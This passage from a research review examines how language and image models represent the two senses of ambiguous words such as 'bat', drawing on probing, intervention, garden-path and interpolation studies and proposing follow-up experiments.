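| Both senses stay active | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The state is neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe trained to separate animal sentences from club sentences roughly measures the quantity in the last column, so it gives the same result for a state with both senses and a state with neither. Checking whether the state lies closer to the animal average or the club average has the same weakness. Two separate probes could tell these cases apart, one trained to separate animals from unrelated nouns such as "coat" and the other to separate sports equipment from the same nouns.

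Continuations can show which sense is the default, but not what the model's state at the ambiguous word contains. Suppose the bat is an animal in 70 of 100 continuations of the same text. The model computed the same state at "bat" each time, and the continuations differed only because their words were chosen at random. The state may contain both senses in unequal amounts, or it may be neutral, with later layers estimating how often each sense occurs in such texts.

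An intervention is more informative. The researcher removes the animal component from the state at "bat", scores the continuations, and then does the same with the club component. If both senses are active, removing either one should shift the predictions towards the other. If only the dominant sense is active, only removing that sense should change the predictions much. If the state is neutral, neither removal should have much effect.

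People can activate both senses of an ambiguous word at first. *I don't believe in word senses* describes experiments on priming, in which one word makes a related word easier to process. "Bank" primes both "river" and "money", but if the context suits only one, "bank" stops priming the other after 50 to 200 milliseconds. *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (2022) cites evidence that people almost always activate the dominant sense of a homonym, even when the context supports the other. Researchers could look for similar effects in language models, but a model need not work the same way.

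### Evidence about default senses

The default reading can differ greatly between prompts. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, had GPT-2 and an older recurrent network continue prompts containing a word that could be a noun or a verb, such as "rings" in "some metal rings". Without a cue, the share of continuations that treated the word as a verb varied widely between prompts, so the models did not simply prefer nouns or verbs. However, these readings differ in grammar as well as meaning, whereas both senses of "bat" here are nouns.

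BERT can also default strongly to one sense of a word. Karidi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth*, hid the one word that showed the sense of an ambiguous verb or preposition and had BERT fill the gap. For "The clip is about a …", its five most likely words were "minute", "year", "second", "day" and "week", all of which give "about" a duration sense. The original sentence ended in "queen", which makes "about" introduce a topic. Across 94 such gaps, BERT's first choice fitted the original sense 39.8% of the time.

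Karidi and colleagues then replaced the input embedding of "about" with a vector that led BERT to reproduce the word's state from the original sentence. The five most likely words became "woman", "girl", "man", "child" and "boy", and the first choice fitted the original sense in 77.6% of all cases. A different vector for the same word can therefore override the default. But "woman" and "girl" are also close to "queen", so the new vector may have carried the missing cue as well as the sense.

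With little context, a model may also fail to separate the senses consistently. *MoVE* (2026) describes an experimental decoder with an extra store of learned vectors and a router that chooses among them. In short contexts, the router's choices for "bank" varied more between sentences with the same sense than between sentences with different senses. In long contexts, the choices differed by 0.104 between senses, about twice the 0.051 within a sense. Ordinary transformers such as Llama and Qwen don't have this router, so the result is only suggestive for them.

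A hidden state may also encode that a sentence is ambiguous. In *Trick or Neat* (2025), probes detected ambiguity from hidden states, sometimes more accurately than the models did when asked directly. The probes could not detect it at the first layer, before context had any effect, so the token at that position was not enough on its own. A model that encodes ambiguity does not necessarily use that information to keep both readings open.

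A researcher could measure sense dominance in a current decoder model by adapting a method from *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms*, which found that people's ratings of a word without context were slightly closer to their ratings of its dominant sense than to those of its other senses. The researcher would compare the model's state at "bat" in several neutral sentences with its average state for each sense. Repeating this for many homonyms would show whether the closest sense is usually the one people judge dominant. The RAW-C dataset already includes human dominance ratings.

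### When another sense is nearby

Coenen and colleagues tested whether using a word in a second sense in the same text could shift BERT's representation of the word away from the correct sense. They took 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". A similar text for "bat" would be "In the cave he fed the bat and in the dugout he swung the bat".

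For each occurrence, they divided the cosine similarity between its state and the average state for its own sense by its similarity to the average for the other sense. A ratio above 1 means the state is closer to the correct sense. In the last layer, joining the sentences lowered the mean ratio from 1.43 to 1.28 and raised the share of occurrences closer to the wrong sense from 2.43% to 8.23%. The second sense therefore had a measurable influence, but more than 90% of occurrences were still closer to the correct sense.

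The influence also affected the directions that best separate senses. Even with the projection that Coenen and colleagues had trained to find these directions, the error rate rose from 2.27% to 7.31%.

They conclude that tokens absorb meaning indiscriminately from all their neighbours. Their control contradicts this, because adding a random sentence did not change the ratios. Something specific to the second sentence must have caused the shift. It could be the topic or the other occurrence of "bat", since an attention head that matches repeated words would connect the two occurrences. Adding "In the dugout he swung the racket" to a sentence about the animal would help separate these explanations, because it keeps the sports topic but leaves out the second "bat".

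In this experiment each occurrence has its own cue. A harder case is a single "bat" preceded by cues for both senses, as in "In the cave the batter dropped his bat". Replacing "cave" with "dugout", and separately "batter" with "keeper", would show how much each cue contributes.

### How BERT revises an earlier word

BERT normally receives a whole text at once. Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024, *When Only Time Will Tell*) imitated left-to-right reading by rerunning it from the start each time they added a word. This let them track how the state at an earlier word changed.

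They studied 281 compounds such as "public service". After "This is the public", the word "public" appears to be the main noun, but adding "service" turns it into a modifier. In the last layer, this moved the state at the first noun by an average cosine distance of almost 0.41. In the comparison sentences for these compounds, which needed no major revision, each new token still moved the state just before it by 0.34 on average. Adding the second noun also moved the first noun's state more than adding a comma did, which leaves "public" as the main noun. Part of the change therefore seems to reflect the noun's new role.

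They also used garden-path sentences, whose beginning suggests one structure until a later word forces another. In "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention", the grant seems to be what the professor noticed until the reader reaches "gained". Adding "that" after "noticed" prevents the misreading. Without "that", BERT's state at "noticed" was at first further from its final value than with it, but the difference between the two versions almost disappeared one word after "gained". BERT therefore appears to form an early interpretation and then revise it.

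These revisions mostly concern sentence structure. The professor's grant, for example, is a sum of money under both readings. Madureira and colleagues also tested words that could be nouns or verbs, which is closer to choosing between senses, but the results were inconclusive. They warn that BERT may treat unfinished sentences unusually because it learned from complete ones. One could test whether a model revises a word's sense by adding "flew" or "splintered" to "The bat" and measuring whether the state at "bat" moves towards the animal or the club. Adding the same verbs to "The coat" would show how much of the movement comes from the verb alone.

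### Where a decoder model can put the correction

Later words cannot change a decoder model's state at "bat", so in "The bat splintered" the model has to make any correction towards the club sense at later tokens. At "splintered", attention can combine the verb with the state at "bat", and later tokens can draw on the result. A pronoun such as "it" or another mention of "bat" could then carry the club sense. If the state at the first "bat" favoured the animal sense, that information remains available to every later token, so the model has to outweigh or ignore it.

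A clear cue after an ambiguous word can evidently control a model's output better than a subtle one before it. When the cue came after the word in Aina and Linzen's prompts, the share of verb readings was close to 0 or 1, as the cue required. The earlier cues, which sometimes worked less well, were only differences in number. For example, "rings" must be a verb in "this metal rings" but is a noun in "these metal rings".

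*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) uses sparse features to study how Pythia-70M, a small decoder model, processes garden-path sentences. A comma following "After the politician signed the bill" would mean that the politician signed the bill, while "was" would make the bill the subject of a new clause. On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active, so the model represented both readings, not just the more likely one. When Hanna and Mueller strengthened the features for one reading and weakened those for the other, the model's preference reversed. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect.

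Hanna and Mueller then examined what happens to these features once the structure of the sentence is clear. "The boy fed the chicken smiled" means that someone fed the boy chicken and he smiled, but people often answer "yes" when asked whether the boy fed the chicken. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, answered similar questions correctly 83.3% of the time for one type of sentence and 70.9% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. The features it used to answer had almost no overlap with those it had used to predict the next word, and changing the earlier features barely affected its accuracy on the questions.

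Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model did not repair its first analysis, but they also found no sign that it built a new one. Many of the features behind its answers just promoted "Yes". The lack of overlap between these features and those behind the first analysis is weaker evidence against repair than it looks. Their method reproduced the full model's behaviour poorly and left out less influential features, which could connect the two stages.

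The result also concerns sentence structure and may not extend to word senses like those of "bat". To test a word sense, the researcher could copy the states at "splintered" and the following tokens into a matched sentence with "flew", one position at a time, and score the continuations each time. If the scores depended on the state at "splintered" in early layers and on the state at the next token in later layers, the correction would have moved from "splintered" to the next token. Repeating the test with "coat" in place of "bat" would again serve as a control.

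### Giving the model the sentence twice

Repeating the input lets a decoder model process "bat" a second time with the whole first copy as context. Springer and colleagues used prompts such as "Rewrite the sentence: x, rewritten sentence: x", where x is the text, and read the states only from the second copy. The request to rewrite encourages the model to use the first copy while it processes the second. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, also repeated the input to compare tokens with the words around them in GPT-2 and newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models.

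Access to later text seems to help models in practice. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), repeating the prompt improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none when Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models answered without reasoning. When the models reasoned first, the effect was neutral to slightly positive, probably because reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the request themselves. The tests did not concern word senses.

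After reading "The bat flew. The bat", a model may expect the text to repeat and predict "flew". A probe on the second "bat" could then distinguish this text from "The bat splintered. The bat" by detecting the predicted verb, without any information about an animal or a club. If the probe did equally well when "coat" replaced "bat", it would probably be detecting the copied verb.

Even with this control, the experiment shows only what the model can represent after reading the sentence twice. In ordinary use, "bat" often appears only once, so the model has to keep the corrected sense at other tokens or work it out again when needed.

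### Pictures that show both senses

Pictures from image generators can show what happens when an ambiguity isn't resolved. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by an encoded version of the prompt. Rassin and colleagues (2022) found that DALL-E 2 often drew both a flying animal and a baseball bat when the prompt contained "bat". White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, found the same effect in some pictures from Stable Diffusion, a smaller model with open weights. One of their prompts was "a baseball bat inside a spooky cave", where "baseball" clearly indicates the club while the cave suggests the animal.

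White and Cotterell suggest that the encoding of "bat" contains both senses added together and that nothing forces the image generator to choose between them. To test whether the generator can draw two things from one combined encoding, they averaged the encodings of two unrelated prompts, such as "dog" and "lake". Of the resulting pictures, 41.5% showed both things, 55.2% showed only one and 3.3% showed neither. They chose pairs that could produce both, so these percentages don't show how often this happens in general. Adding the encodings of "cat" and "dog" instead gave a hybrid animal.

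They also edited the encoding of "bat". They estimated a direction for each sense from prompts such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker". Removing one sense's contribution and strengthening the other's produced pictures of only the intended sense. This shows that the encoding affects which bat appears, but the directions may also reflect caves and lockers, since the prompts changed the place along with the sense.

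White and Cotterell found that the encodings of ambiguous sentences usually had negative components along both sense directions, which does not fit a simple sum of the two senses. They had built each direction to be nearly at right angles to the encodings for the other sense, so an average of the two senses' encodings should have had positive components along both. The ambiguous encoding of "bat" may instead be closer to a neutral state, from which the image generator can still develop either sense or both.

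*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced which sparse features contributed to the image generator FLUX.1's processing of the prompt "a bat". Features for the animal, for baseball and for parties were active together, but the model drew a flying bat in all five attempts. The images alone would have suggested that only the animal sense was active.

Mazur and colleagues then multiplied the activity of five features related to baseball. With a factor of 30, 33% of the pictures from ten prompts showed the baseball sense, and with a factor of 100, 70% did. Multiplying has no effect on a feature whose activity is zero, so at least some of these features must already have been active. But the large factors suggest that their normal influence was weak.

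Likewise, even if every continuation of "He saw a bat" mentions wings, the club sense may still be present in a language model's hidden states. White and Cotterell point out that a picture can include both objects, whereas a text generator must eventually select a word. That word may leave the sense open, as in "He saw a bat yesterday", and the choice becomes visible only when the model produces a word such as "wings" or "handle".

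### Gradual or abrupt change

If a model's state at "bat" moved steadily from the animal towards the club, its predictions might change steadily too, or they might stay with the animal for most of the way and then switch. To find out, a researcher can take the two states $A$ and $B$ and insert a mixture of them,

$$h(\alpha) = A + \alpha\,(B-A),$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, and observe the output at each step.

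Janiak and colleagues did this with pairs of prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo, two families of decoder models with up to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the state at the last token after the first layer. When the prompts led to quite different predictions, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off. For very similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training. In models with random weights, the output changed almost steadily, so the jumps come from training.

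Janiak and colleagues did not test word senses. The animal and club senses of "bat" could behave like the study's dissimilar prompts, because the senses are unrelated, or like its similar prompts, because the word and the grammar stay the same. The study also found no such jumps in Gemma, so the answer may depend on the model.

A steady change can look abrupt when it is plotted as a probability. Suppose the log odds of the animal sense fall evenly from 6 to −6 as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. Its probability then falls from 0.998 to 0.002, and more than half of that fall occurs between $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. A researcher should therefore plot the log ratio of animal words to club words as well as their probabilities. The jumps that Janiak and colleagues found also appeared in the scores before the conversion to probabilities, so the choice of scale did not cause them.

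Averaging over words can make abrupt switches look gradual. If ten homonyms each switch senses abruptly but at different values of $\alpha$, their average curve will slope gently. Telling abrupt switches from gradual ones therefore requires the curves for individual words.

The middle of the path between the animal and the club may also represent neither sense, even though it is the average of two points that each represent one. Karidi and colleagues explored BERT's input space and found regions in which an ambiguous word kept a single sense. Some of these regions had "sense voids" between them, where BERT's predictions did not fit any recognisable sense.

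Ordinary text may never produce such mixtures, but a researcher could compare them with the state at "bat" in a neutral sentence, such as "He saw a bat." Inserting that state into the same test sentence would show which mixture gives the most similar predictions. If that mixture is close to the point where the predictions switch, a small change in wording could switch the model from one sense to the other. If it is far inside the animal region, a cue for the club would have to be much stronger.
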